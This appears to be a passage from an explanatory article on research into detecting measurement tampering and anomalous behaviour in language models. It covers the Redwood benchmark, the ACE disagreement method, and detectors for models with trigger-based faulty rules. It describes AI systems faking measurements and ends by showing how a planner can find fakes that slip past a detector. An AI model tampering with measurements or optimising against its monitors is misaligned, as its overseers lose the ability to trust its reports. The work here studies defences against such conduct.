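*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces four text datasets for this purpose. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the outcome. The *untrusted* examples include *fake positives*, where every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't occur, and *real positives*, where every measurement is positive and the outcome did occur. People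 developing a detector can use all the measurements, but they aren't given the true outcome of any untrusted example.

One collection consists of short computer programs, each with code meant to protect a diamond in a vault and code meant to steal it. Three measurements then check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the theft code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while the protection code has changed the functions that report the shine and the description. Each version of this collection has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives.

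Roger and colleagues trained language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried to turn these models into detectors. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The simplest detectors were models trained to predict whether all measurements would be positive, either on trusted examples alone or on all examples. Among the more elaborate methods, *probing for evidence of tampering* did best overall. It relies on failed tampering attempts, which are recognizable because the measurements disagree, as when the shine is right but the hardness is wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish these failed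 attempts from trusted examples. They then applied it to examples where all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering would resemble failed tampering inside the model.

Another method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, is meant to make the model's overall prediction depend on the diamond itself. It trains that prediction on all the trusted examples but leaves out the untrusted ones in which some measurement is negative. This weakens the training pressure to connect signs of tampering to the overall prediction.

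| Collection | Measurements | Hidden outcome | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Shine, hardness, printed description | Is the diamond in the vault? | Four methods beat the simple detectors |
| Generated stories | An auditor's three checks on an AI's profits | Did the AI reach its profit target? | Probing for evidence did best but was far from perfect; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
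| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Did the original text meet a given condition? | Probing for evidence beat the simple detectors |
| Function correctness | Results of test cases | Is the program correct? | No method clearly beat the simple detectors |

For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true outcomes, which a real owner wouldn't have. On the stories, such a probe was almost perfect, so the model's internal activity contained the answer and the detectors failed to extract it. On the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues write in one place that the best detectors nearly matched such a probe, but in another that they fell well short of it.

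The function correctness collection shows a different kind of failure, in which the model predicted the measurements poorly. Its AUROC for individual tests was 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues consider this the main reason for the low scores, since a model that can't predict test results may have little knowledge to elicit.

Looking for failed attempts also requires measurements that contain more than a single yes or no, as Roger and colleagues note. The small vault doesn't meet this requirement, because its camera shows only "present" or "absent" and a single reading like that can't be inconsistent. They add that video from one camera may be enough, since a poor forgery can look inconsistent. Tampering that either works perfectly or does nothing would leave no failed attempts to learn from.

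### Detection since 2023

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that doesn't need the untrusted measurements. Several rules fit the labelled data, so the method tries to learn all of them. With two rules, it trains two classifiers to answer every labelled example correctly. It also gives them unlabelled examples from the wider range of situations, selects those on which they already seem most likely to disagree, and trains each classifier to be more confident in its own answer on those.

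In the vault example, one classifier might learn to track whether the camera image shows the diamond, and the other whether the diamond is actually there. The owner could then inspect the vault in a case where the two disagree and keep the classifier that was right. This takes very few inspections, but they must include a case of tampering. The method fails if neither classifier tracks the diamond itself. For example, one might track the camera image and the other the reading of a pressure plate that somebody has also falsified.

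The method needs a minimum for how often the rules disagree among the unlabelled examples. Across six collections of images and text, Daniels and colleagues found that a minimum of 10% worked best when the rules disagreed in 10% of cases. A minimum of 50% worked poorly whenever the true rate was lower, because it forced the classifiers to disagree about cases where the rules agree. Daniels and colleagues also give a way to estimate the true rate from the unlabelled examples, so the owner doesn't have to know it beforehand. On Redwood's benchmark, they report results competitive with those of earlier methods, but not a solution to the task.

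This approach is consistent with the theorem of Friedl and colleagues. The inspection supplies a true label from outside the original training data, so the evaluator's knowledge now covers one more kind of situation. The theorem still applies to any situation outside that knowledge.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler form of anomaly detection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question came with one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it came with another. Each detector learned what the model's internal activity looks like on easy questions with correct answers. It then had to identify uses of the faulty rule among harder questions with new names. Most of the detectors measured how far the activity was from normal, whereas ARC proposes explaining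 that activity.

The average AUROC across detectors on addition was 0.86 for Mistral and 0.93 for Llama, and the best detectors reached 1.00. The averages on judging a text's sentiment were 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, even though Llama had clearly learned to use the faulty rule on that task. Among detectors trained only on normal examples, the best average over all tasks was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama.

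Combining detectors is unlikely to help much. Across tasks, the scores of detectors based on the model's activity had correlations of 0.97 or more with each other, so these detectors probably pick up the same differences. Detectors based on how each part of the network affects the answer were less similar to the rest, but a simple combination of the two kinds did no better. Some of the success in an easier version of the test may have come from recognising names. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, detection became harder on most tasks.

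They conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. The two models they tested are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and it isn't clear whether detection gets easier or harder as models improve. Detection was harder on Llama, the more capable of the two, but two models are too few to show a trend.

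All three studies used fixed sets of examples, so no agent was searching for actions that would get past the detector. A planner searches for such actions if the detector's score is part of its reward. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, better than most of these results, and a planner picks the highest-scoring plan from one honest plan and 100 that fake the outcome. On average, five of the fakes will score higher than the honest plan.
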